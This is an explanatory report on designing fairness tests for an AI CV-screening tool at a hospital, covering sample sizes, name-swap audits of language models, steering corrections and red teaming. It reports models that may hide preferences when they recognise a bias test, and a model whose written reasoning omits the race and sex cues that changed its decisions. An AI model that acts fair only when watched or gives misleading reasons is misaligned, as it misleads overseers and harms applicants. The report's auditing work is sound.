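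The checklist from Madaio et al. includes the options of abandoning the system and shutting it down, but it does not specify who may do either. This omission is serious because an option to stop does little good if only the project's sponsor can use it. The plan should name someone whose budget and reputation do not depend on the release, along with a deputy. It should also distinguish the hospital's power to stop using the tool from the power to withdraw it from other customers, which only the company has.

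### Finding out who belongs to which group

These comparisons all require group labels, and each way of getting them has its own errors and privacy problems. European Union law also limits when a team may use the more sensitive labels.

Asking people is usually the most accurate method for ethnicity, disability and other things people know best about themselves. The main error comes from those who don't answer. Applicants who expect discrimination may be the most likely to leave the question blank, and the test then misses the people it was meant to protect. The categories can also be too coarse. The US government's standard has seven for race and ethnicity and invites people to choose several, but *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* notes that American health systems do not collect such data uniformly. Obermeyer and colleagues used self-reported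 race from hospital records and counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, so they could not study people with overlapping racial and ethnic identities. Applicants also have to reveal something sensitive to an organisation that is judging them, so the hospital should keep the answers away from the recruiters and the tool.

Linking applications to existing records, such as a population register, avoids asking applicants an extra question and getting blank answers. But the records may be out of date or may describe something other than what the test needs. For example, a register that lists country of birth will not identify immigrants' children who were born in the country. People also gave that information for another purpose and may not know about the link, which creates a new file that can leak.

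A team can infer group membership from names or addresses without anyone's cooperation, but this means giving people a sensitive label without their knowledge, and some of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels tend to make a real gap look smaller. For example, suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the true selection rates are 15% for the minority and 20% for everyone else. If the method recognises 80% of the minority and mislabels 5% of the rest, and its errors are unrelated to selection, the measured rates would be about 17.7% and 19.9%, a gap of about 2 percentage points instead of 5.

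| | Minority | Everyone else | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "minority" | 400 | 475 | 17.7% |
| Labelled "not minority" | 100 | 9,025 | 19.9% |

More than half of the people labelled "minority" are not in the minority, and the measured gap has shrunk from five points to 2.2. This assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to how the tool treats people. If the tool reacts to names, it will probably treat minority applicants with majority-sounding names better than other minority applicants, and the measured gap could be too large or too small. A team that has to use inferred labels should collect real ones from a sample of people and publish the error rates.

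### How many people a test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to be able to notice selection rates of 20% for one group and 15% for another. Two conventions determine the size of the test. A 5% significance level means that if the groups are really treated alike, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that if the gap is real, the test detects it 80% of the time. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

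n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. With rates of 0.20 and 0.15, this gives 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 people per group.

If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, the system must process about 18,000 people to include 900 from that group. If the team compares the smaller group with all other applicants instead of with an equal number of them, it needs only about 8,500 applicants, some 430 of them from the smaller group. That total rises to about 10,500 if the smaller group has the higher selection rate. The table assumes that the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants and has the lower rate.

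| Selection rates | People per group | Applicants in all, comparing equal numbers | Applicants in all, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| 20% and 15% | 900 | 18,000 | 8,500 |
| 20% and 18% | 6,000 | 120,000 | 61,000 |

The required sample size also depends on the fairness measure. To compare false discovery rates of 20% and 15%, a team needs about 900 flagged people per group. If the system flags one person in five, that means 4,500 people per group, or a total sample of 90,000 if the smaller group is 5% of it and the team compares equal numbers from each group. Poor labels increase the required sample size further. With the inferred labels described above, the requirement of 8,500 grows to about 29,000.

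### When the group is too small

The hospital has 2,000 applicants a year, so it can expect about 100 from a group that makes up 5%. With so few, it would miss a real gap between rates of 20% and 15% nearly three times out of four. If it observed exactly those rates, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 12-point disadvantage for the small group to a 2-point advantage. The hospital could truthfully report "no significant difference", but readers would learn almost nothing from that. To show that the gap is smaller than five points, it would need the whole interval to lie below five, which takes about 1,000 people per group even if the tool treats both groups identically.

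There are several ways round the shortage, all with drawbacks:

- Add applicants. Hospitals that use the same version and settings can pool their results. One hospital can also run stored applications through the tool. Five years' worth would include about 500 members of the group, although older applications may differ from today's and nobody will act on the new rankings.
- Sample the smaller group more heavily. Madaio et al. suggest this for test data but warn against overburdening the group, whose members could find themselves in one study after another.
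- Compare scores instead of selections. To detect the two-point gap in scores from the earlier example, the hospital needs about 390 people per group. To detect the effect of that gap on selection at a cut-off of 80, it needs about 3,600. The weakness is that a gap in scores is only a rough guide to lost interviews.
- Use matched cases. Testers can write as many pairs as they like, but they learn only about the signal they change.
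- Read everything. Two recruiters can go through 100 applications by hand in a few days, and they may spot a misread diploma that no statistic would reveal.

If none of this is enough, the hospital should state the smallest gap its test could have found. It then has to decide whether it can accept the uncertainty, perhaps by restricting the tool to a less consequential use. Dropping the small group from the test is the worst choice, though probably the easiest.

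Overlapping groups make the shortage worse. Suppose the tool selects 30% of younger women and older men but only 10% of older women and younger men, with 100 applicants in each of the four groups. Women and men both have a selection rate of 20%, and so do younger and older applicants. Comparing selection rates by sex and age separately will therefore show no difference.

Testing every combination is not a solution, however. Two sexes, three age bands and four ethnic groups make 24 combinations, many of them tiny. Testing each at the 5% level gives a roughly 70% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. A reasonable compromise is to name in the plan a few combinations that raise specific concerns, and to treat a surprising result in any other combination as grounds for a new test.

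### Asking the people who bear the risk

Much of the plan depends on judgements about harm, which are often made by people who would not suffer it. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, which suggest that a team would be poor at imagining itself in an applicant's position.

In one study, participants chose between waiting longer, for example eight weeks, for a human to decide a benefit claim and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more reluctant to accept the AI than non-recipients were. Some participants also predicted the other group's answers. Non-recipients consistently overestimated how far recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy, while recipients predicted more accurately. Telling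 people that they could appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly.

The choices were hypothetical and concerned welfare, not recruitment. They also measured willingness to accept a system, not the harm it does. But the finding about prediction is a problem for any design team whose members have never claimed benefits. Polling the general public doesn't solve it. Only about a fifth of the American participants, who were representative of the population, received benefits, so an overall average would mostly reflect people with little at stake.

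Affected people can contribute most before the team has chosen the target and the measure. Applicants could tell the hospital whether they would answer a question about ethnicity, and which mistakes in reading a CV would harm them most. Consultation should allow for unwelcome answers. The checklist from Madaio et al. has the team consider whether any group would prefer that the system not exist, and what that group would want instead.

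### What goes wrong in practice

Teams that try to plan such tests struggle with nearly every entry. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. On one team building a fraud detector, the fraud specialists wanted it strict, the business side wanted it lenient, and the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team eventually gave in to the business side, and the people whose payments the system might wrongly block took no part in the discussion.

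Teams also chose groups for poor reasons. Some favoured groups they already had data on, or groups whose complaints might embarrass the company. Three of the seven teams that completed the workshops considered giving priority to gaps that were easy to fix, such as those affecting speakers of British English, who are not the people language software treats worst. Because privacy rules prevented them from getting group labels, several teams thought of testing on their own colleagues' data, though one participant recognised that this data would come from "people who type like us".

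Madaio and colleagues encouraged the teams to keep planning between the two workshop sessions, which were two to six weeks apart, but none had discussed the topics when they returned. Participants blamed pressure to release quickly and a lack of money for collecting data.

*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from interviews with 22 people at a large South American software company. Testing was mostly improvised, and data scientists and programmers did most of it, with little involvement from the company's professional testers. Interviewees lacked data on under-represented groups and often had no clear measure of fairness, so they used general measures such as accuracy instead. One pointed out that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced. For example, a system that is wrong about everyone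 in a group making up 5% of the data can still be 95% accurate.

Both studies are small. People who volunteer to talk about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so usual practice may be worse than the interviews suggest.

### Two planning aids

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed Microsoft's checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to address such problems, as they describe in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They found that fairness work was often improvised and depended on a few committed individuals. Practitioners thought a checklist could give those individuals some formal backing, but only if it fitted their existing work and their organisation supported it. In aviation, however, pilots skipped or merged checklist items that they thought redundant, and missed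 critical actions as a result.

For the design stage, the checklist covers the intended use, the people affected, the types of harm, the fairness criteria, the acceptable deviation from them, and the data needed to assess them. It has no item for measuring the baseline process and no guidance on sample size. It addresses the choice of target only indirectly, among the assumptions a team should examine. A hospital could use the checklist to draft the first half of a plan but would have to add most of the numbers itself.

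The other, more general aid is *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as a draft for comment in August 2026. The comment period closed on 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation uses the framework to build its own assessment from "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure.

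*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists four stages in NIST's draft framework: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The framework has no standard set of tests to pass. According to Marks, a risk consultant, the draft warns that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target, and recommends combining several methods, including real-world testing, instead of relying on benchmarks alone.

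This flexibility suits the variety of AI systems better than a fixed list does, but it is risky because the process starts from the organisation's own objectives. A company that cares only about speed could complete all four stages without comparing any groups, whereas a team following the checklist has to consider who might be harmed. Using the checklist to set the objectives and the NIST framework to organise the testing would cover more than either does alone.

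Marks adds questions that managers should ask before relying on an evaluation, including "What didn't we test?" The hospital with 100 applicants from its smaller group would have to include in its answer any gap in selection rates of less than about nine percentage points.

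## During development: matched cases run through the configured system

A matched-case test works even when few applicants come from small groups, because testers can make the same CV represent either group by changing the name. They then count how often the change alters the decision.

The method comes from field experiments on employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés under distinctively White or distinctively Black names. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* Kline, Rose and Walters scaled the experiment up in 2022 to about 83,000 applications at 108 large American companies, and found that the callback rate at the same employer was 1.6 percentage points higher for White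 names.

Testers can run the same résumé through software under different names any number of times, whereas an employer would notice the duplicate. The method also works for decisions other than hiring, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) applies it to medical treatment.

### Running the test

For the nurse-recruitment tool, the steps are as follows.

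1. Collect real CVs, such as last year's, and remove whatever identifies the applicant. Include plenty that score near the cut-off, because a small change in score only alters the decision there. (The measured gap will then be larger than among ordinary applicants, unless the testers weight the results.)
2. Make two versions of each CV. To signal sex, change the name, title, pronouns and email address together, or the CV will contradict itself. Use dozens of names for each group, since a test with one name on each side may only measure a reaction to those two names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex.
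3. Keep everything else as the hospital will have it, including the model version, instructions, job advertisement, attached documents, settings, cut-off score and number of places. If applicants compete for places, change one CV at a time and leave the rest of the list alone.
4. Submit the two versions separately and in random order.
5. Run each version several times, to learn how often the tool changes its answer when nothing in the CV has changed.
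6. Compare decisions as well as scores, and read the CVs whose outcome changed.

Showing the tool both versions together can make the test useless. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models the same profile under four names, each suggesting a different race, and asked them to rank the four. The models ranked all four equal every time. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of bias or fairness in 89% of cases. But they also ranked the profiles equal when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the result cannot show whether they were suppressing a preference or had none.

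List order also matters. When the four profiles differed in quality, the one listed first gained about 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any group of names.

Testers should also check that their test can detect a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps of known size in some of their data. Their analysis measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. They also found that they had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications in one of their side experiments. The apparent gap of 0.32 points shrank to 0.01 once they compared applications of similar strength.

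### Counting the changed decisions

Suppose the testers run 1,000 résumés in two versions, A and B, with these results.

| | Accepted in version B | Rejected in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in version A | 200 | 60 |
| Rejected in version A | 30 | 710 |

The tool accepts 26% of the résumés in version A and 23% in version B, so the gap is 3 percentage points. The 910 résumés with the same outcome in both versions say nothing about the direction of any bias. The evidence lies in the other 90, the discordant pairs. If the name made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

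z = (60 − 30) ÷ √(60 + 30) ≈ 3.2

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly one to five points.

Acceptance rates of 26% and 23% in two separate groups of 1,000 applicants would not differ significantly (z ≈ 1.6). Applicants differ in training and experience, and this variation can hide a small gap. Pairing removes it because both versions of a résumé have the same training and experience. To detect this gap with 80% power, a comparison of separate groups needs about 3,200 applicants in each. With pairing, the hospital needs about 780 résumés, each run in both versions, and none has to come from a member of the smaller group.

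Matching helps less if the tool gives different answers to the same résumé. Suppose this randomness adds 200 discordant pairs, split evenly, so that the counts become 160 and 130. The gap is still 3 points, but z falls to about 1.8 and the test no longer detects it. Running each version of a résumé ten times and comparing their acceptance rates reduces this noise. The repeated runs don't add cases, so the sample size for 1,000 résumés is still 1,000.

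The hospital's plan allows one group's rate to be as low as four-fifths (80%) of another's. Here the ratio is within that limit, since 23% is 88% of 26%. But the limit is meant for real groups, whose qualifications may differ. A name has no bearing on nursing, so a matched-case test can reasonably have a much stricter limit.

### Company details and a strict selection rule

The advice to keep the deployed instructions and selectivity rests largely on an experiment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), by an independent researcher and an Anthropic employee. They started from earlier tests in which an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. They changed the names and pronouns on real résumés from information technology workers, then asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every request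 included one of four anti-bias instructions, and the results below are averages over the four unless stated otherwise.

With a simple request, the models looked fair. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also added a rule to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, and 15 with some single anti-bias instructions. Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11.

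The gaps were hard to predict. With details about Meta and a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write brief reasoning first, then returned with the top-10% rule. A hospital that tested the tool without written explanations and later switched them on would therefore be using a different system from the one it tested. (*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), an audit of anonymised résumés, runs every test both ways for this reason.)

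Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted one possible cause, the diversity language in Meta's description of itself.

Part of the explanation may be that the simple tests were too easy for candidates to pass. Four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates in the simple setting, which left few borderline cases where a name could change the decision. They accepted between 40% and 83% in the realistic setting. The wording of a selection rule also doesn't reliably predict how many candidates a model will accept. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule, but accepted 39% when told instead that there were 20 interviews for more than 200 applicants. Testers should therefore copy the instruction and also measure the selection rate it produces.

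#### Removing names and reading explanations

Removing names did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly White ones in the same cities and of broadly similar academic standing, Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. A college can signal more than race, but a correction aimed at race reduced the gap, which suggests race was at least part of the cause.

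The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns, but its reasoning for those résumés never mentioned race or sex. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. Both times it praised the candidate's long experience and criticised the government background and the résumé's format, but it weighed these points differently. A recruiter who read only one of the explanations would find nothing wrong with it.

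#### Correcting the model from inside

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and sex inside the model. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. They collected the activations for artificial texts about, say, Black and White people, averaged each set and took the difference. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, u, along which the model's numbers tend to vary with race. They did the same for sex. Whenever the model reads a résumé, the correction changes each list of numbers, v, to

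v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the text's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The correction moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves their positions along other directions unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied it to every layer of the model and every piece of text.

The correction cut the gaps to below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. It also worked for the college test and for a second company, General Motors, although the directions came from unrelated artificial texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.5 points or less for two models, by 1.1 for the third and by 3.7 for the fourth.

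As another side effect, the correction raised the acceptance rate of one model, Gemma-3 12B, from 53.5% to 67.0% in the realistic setting. A rise this large suggests that the correction also made the model more lenient, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias. Bringing two groups to a level between their old rates moves the average by at most half the gap. A company that uses this method should reset the cut-off and then repeat the matched-case test. The hospital can't use the method without access to the model's internals, which commercial suppliers rarely give.

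The study compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, and most of its requests had no detailed job description. The models it tested are also well over a year old, so the 12-point gap is a reason to test in realistic conditions, not an estimate for current tools.

### Why the 2026 audits disagree

Gao and colleagues ran the largest of these résumé audits, with 24,024 pairs for each of 14 models and 6,006 real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted 953 applicants only under the White name and 443 only under the Black name, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in the same direction as in the field experiments. The other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black names, of up to 3.0 points. For sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

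The reversal is striking, but the evidence for the earlier pattern comes from a single model. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. That fits OpenAI's models, where the racial gap had shrunk to almost nothing by March 2026, but the audit did not test the cause.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for bias. One language model suggests features of an application that might sway a decision, other models write versions with and without each feature, and McNemar's test identifies the features that change decisions. Dropping unpromising features early saved about a third of the runs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. Testers who only swapped names would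 have missed this. The search reports only biases that a model seldom cites in its reasoning, but a fairness test should also report those it cites often, because applicants can be denied loans in both cases.

Two other audits found disadvantages for women. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the wording of the job advertisement as well as the candidate.

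| Audit | What differed between candidates | What the models decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Name and pronouns, or college | Whether to interview, given company details | Up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Whether to call back, with one short instruction | Newer models neutral or in favour of Black and female names |
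| Arcuschin and colleagues | Name, pronouns and many other features | Whether to interview | About 3 to 5 points, in favour of Black and female candidates |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, shortlisting or ranking, with minimal instructions | No gap that survived correction for the number of comparisons |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns and descriptive words | Salary estimate | Men's versions 1.0% to 2.8% higher |
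| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Stated sex or race | How well a job suits the candidate | Lower scores for women and non-White candidates with some advertisements |

The top three broadly agree, as expected for Arcuschin and colleagues, who reused the résumés of Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran found a gap in shortlisting between Black and White names of only 0.2 points, with a confidence interval that excludes anything above about half a point in either direction, so they would easily have detected a 12-point gap. But their test gave the models no information about company culture and no strict limit on places. It also used only twelve hiring profiles, and a profile that is clearly good or clearly bad under every name cannot reveal a gap. The models may have become fairer, or the test may have resembled the simple setting in which older models also looked fair.

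The salary result differs partly because setting pay is a different decision from choosing whom to interview. A model can recommend more women for interviews and still suggest paying them less. Gao and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.1 points for callbacks, while the one tested by Keita and colleagues estimated higher salaries for men. The hospital should therefore test every output it plans to use.

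In the salary audit, the men's versions also contained words such as "decisive" and the women's versions words such as "empathetic". A follow-up on 300 résumés tested the effect of this wording separately from that of name, title and pronouns. With the wording held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models when the instructions described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they described a senior expert. Masculine wording raised it in all eight combinations of model and instructions. A tester who had changed everything at once could not have told whether to fix the models' reaction to names or to wording.

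Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small models that can run on a home computer. They stated the candidate's sex or race outright and found that this label accounted for most of the effect. Job advertisements full of words such as "competitive" lowered the scores of women, and those asking for "cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. Both findings are compatible with a null result for names in larger models with neutral advertisements.

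Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* that the kind of signal used to indicate a user's race affected models' answers more than the race it indicated. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law, indicating race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced little difference between the answers given to Black and White users. Dialect and explicit labels often produced differences, sometimes in opposite directions for the same model.

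A hospital can use published audits to find signals and conditions worth testing, then test them on its own tool, since choosing the best audit cannot settle these questions.

### Small choices that change the verdict

Even when the model stays the same, ordinary choices about the test can determine which product looks fairest. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) show this with four case studies in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*.

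In one experiment, researchers tested a tool that summarises résumés for a hiring manager. They put four names, each suggesting a different racial or ethnic group, on 250 otherwise identical résumés for a social work job, and had five small models summarise them. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Llama-2-7B scored best, and its scores were nearly equal across groups. But when another language model acted as the hiring manager and read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it selected White candidates for interviews at a rate about 5 percentage points higher than Black or Hispanic candidates. With summaries from Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap was under 2 points.

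The bias was mostly in the summaries. The gap became much smaller when Llama-2-7B summarised résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterwards. In an example from another model, "John Harris" got a longer, warmer summary than "Diego Hernandez" and was chosen for the interview, although the summary for Hernandez had the better ROUGE score. Length and tone would have been more useful measures than ROUGE here. The manager was simulated, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real managers.

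In another case study, on red teaming, the researchers used seven language models to write questions meant to provoke offensive answers about women, and put the questions to four chatbots. Llama3-8B was the worst of the four on the combined results, but a tester who had used only Mistral-7B to write the questions would have ranked Llama3-8B the best.

The length of the conversation also mattered. When Zollo and colleagues asked hostile questions about gay people at the start of a conversation, Gemma-2-2B looked worse than the larger Gemma-2-9B. When the questions came after a few ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health, the larger model was consistently worse.

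The last case study varied a user-adjustable setting in an image generator that controls how closely new pictures resemble known ones. At a low setting of 3, a classifier rated pictures of White, Black, Asian and Latina women as about equally sexualised. At 7 and above, it rated the pictures of Latina women as far more sexualised than the rest.

These models are old and mostly small, so their rankings no longer matter, but testers today face the same choices. The test plan should therefore specify in advance which versions of a test to run, just as it specifies the measures. For the recruitment tool, that means testing every setting recruiters can change, both at the start of a working session and late in it.

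### What a changed name leaves out

A name can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as a group, so a reaction to a name may partly be a reaction to class. A model may also fail to detect the signal, in which case a finding of no gap shows nothing about how it treats the group. Keita and colleagues checked whether four models could identify the group each résumé was meant to suggest. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. Names do not signal characteristics such as disability, so testers need another signal, such as membership of an association.

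Real groups also differ in more than their names. Nurses trained abroad have different diplomas, and women may have more career breaks. A name-swap test holds these differences constant, so it can't show that the tool undervalues a foreign diploma. The hospital can write pairs that differ in the diploma, but then someone who knows nursing has to judge whether the two diplomas are equivalent.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, addressed this problem by building 60,884 artificial résumés in which names, addresses, education and experience are related roughly as they are in the American population. They then estimated how much of a gap in scores came from qualifications, how much from names and addresses, and how much remained as a direct effect of sex or race. In 6 of 120 test combinations, opposing effects cancelled out, so the overall scores looked equal. This breakdown of the gap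 depends on treating education and years of experience as legitimate requirements, which the hospital would have to justify for each job.

A tool can treat two versions of a case equally and still make the wrong decision. For example, a tool that rejected every nurse would pass the test. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), many models chose the clearly better-qualified candidate less than 90% of the time when the two résumés were most alike. The hospital should add some pairs in which one nurse is clearly better qualified and check that the tool prefers her under every name.

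Finally, matched-case tests don't include human decisions. A 3-point gap in the tool's recommendations could shrink or persist once recruiters act on them, or grow if recruiters trust the tool more when it confirms what they already think.

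## During development: tests with people

The next tests include the people whom matched-case tests leave out. The cases are still invented, so nobody loses a job if the tool fails. The right design depends on what the test is meant to find out.

| Question | Design | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the tool cause a serious harm at all? | Red teaming | Ask people to provoke demeaning summaries |
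| How often do ordinary users run into a problem, and which users? | Field test | Watch people do normal tasks with the tool |
| Does the tool's advice change what staff decide? | Decision experiment | Give recruiters CVs with different advice, assigned at random |

Red teaming is most useful early, while the company can still change the tool easily. A field test needs a version that works well enough for ordinary tasks, but a decision experiment needs only a realistic screen, because researchers can write the advice themselves. Some systems don't need all three. A story app for children doesn't need a decision experiment because it gives no advice to staff, and a red team has very little to attack in a risk score that appears as a single number.

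### Running red teaming and field tests

*Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, describes how to set up red teaming and field tests within CIRCLE, a framework for testing AI systems where people use them. Its example is a hypothetical school worried about pupils relying too heavily on a chatbot, so the paper reports no results. Most of the procedure also suits fairness testing.

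Evaluators break down the concerns of the people affected into behaviour that an observer can see. Each concern gets its own task of 10 to 15 minutes. If the hospital worries that recruiters will overlook nurses who trained abroad, it could ask recruiters to shortlist from a dozen made-up applications and observe whether they open a low-ranked CV with a foreign diploma. Observers should not help participants. They can reset the tool between tasks so that earlier prompts don't influence later ones, but some sessions should run without a reset because a chatbot can behave differently late in a conversation.

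Briggs and colleagues recommend keeping transcripts, questionnaires and any problems that users flag, as well as evidence of what people do outside the tool, which testers can easily miss. If a recruiter has to look up a foreign diploma in a search engine because the tool can't read it, the problem won't appear in the tool's log.

They suggest a one-day workshop for red teaming, with a narrow theme and a mixed group. The hospital could choose career breaks as its theme and invite recruiters, nurses and IT staff. Participants might demand a two-line summary, pretend to be a ward manager in a hurry or ask which applicants are likely to need time off. They would record the exact wording of their prompts, the replies and the conditions under which any safeguard worked or failed.

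Red teamers should also note whether an ordinary user could plausibly write the same prompt. A demeaning summary that takes an hour of trickery to produce is less worrying for the hospital than one that appears whenever a recruiter types "keep it short". The proportion of successful attacks depends mostly on the attackers' skill and persistence, and a red team that finds nothing may have tried the wrong things.

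### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried red teaming, field testing and scripted tests on the same applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips.

The ARIA pilot measured validity, meaning how well an application met the requirements of its intended use. In its instructions to red teamers, NIST (2025) called the meal planner a "stand-in for risks related to AI personalization such as harmful bias". The earlier *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) had linked the meal planner to worse performance for some groups of users, and had listed demographic differences among the questions for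 field testing. But the published scores do not compare groups, and the pilot produced no finding about fairness.

Testing how a meal planner handles allergies is also an imperfect stand-in for testing it for bias, because users tell the planner about their allergies, whereas bias often involves something they never mention. A planner could avoid every allergen that users list and still give worse recipes to people who write in a regional dialect.

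The pilot's value for fairness testing is therefore its method. For the meal planner, the scripted test (which NIST calls model testing) used eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Red teamers tried to make the planner suggest prohibited ingredients or withhold suitable recipes. Field testers chatted with the planner for as long as they liked to plan a meal around their own diet or preferences, then filled in a questionnaire.

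#### From answers to a score

Seven annotators read 508 dialogues from the pilot and made 1,582 annotations on questions such as whether the application had broken a rule or given outdated information. Field testers rated the applications on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, and said whether the planner's suggestions conflicted with their diet.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combined these answers. It converted them to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher means riskier, and summarised the answers to each question. It then averaged across questions, separately for annotators and testers, using the median for field testers and the mean for everyone else. The average of the two results is the score for that type of test, and the highest of the three types becomes the overall score. The meal planner's scores work out as follows:

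- Model testing: 6.30, from annotators only
- Red teaming: (3.74 + 3.05) ÷ 2 ≈ 3.39
- Field testing: (3.56 + 2.03) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.80
- Overall: 6.30, the highest of the three

The table compares them with the television application's scores. The rows marked "same five questions" are recalculated from NIST's figures, using only the questions that annotators answered in all three types of test.

| | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
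|---|---|---|---|
| Television, published score | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Television, same five questions | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner, published score | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Meal planner, same five questions | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

In the published scores, the television application looks safest in the scripted test and riskiest in the field test, while the meal planner shows the reverse. NIST warns against comparing the two applications with each other because they did different tasks. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the meal planner's results may have arisen because users missed problems that annotators spotted, because the model handles scripted prompts badly, or because the scripts don't resemble real use. They add that its high scores in the scripted test came from small samples.

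The television application's result depends partly on the scoring. On the five shared questions, red teaming rather than field testing gives it the worst score. Using the mean of the field testers' five question scores (3.33) instead of the median (5.00) would also lower the field-test score from 4.29 to about 3.46, just below the red-teaming score. A team that adopts this method should therefore write the formula into its test plan before it sees any answers.

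Testers and annotators also judged different things. Field testers gave the television application a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, but annotators gave it 3.26 for breaking its rules. Annotators also counted cases in which it withheld information it should have given, which testers were not asked about. The questionnaires had no question about stereotyping either, so a fairness test would have to add one. Even then, users see only their own conversations and cannot tell whether other people get better answers. Finding such a gap requires comparing groups, but the pilot's scores came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. A comparison of two groups drawn from 19 people would reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

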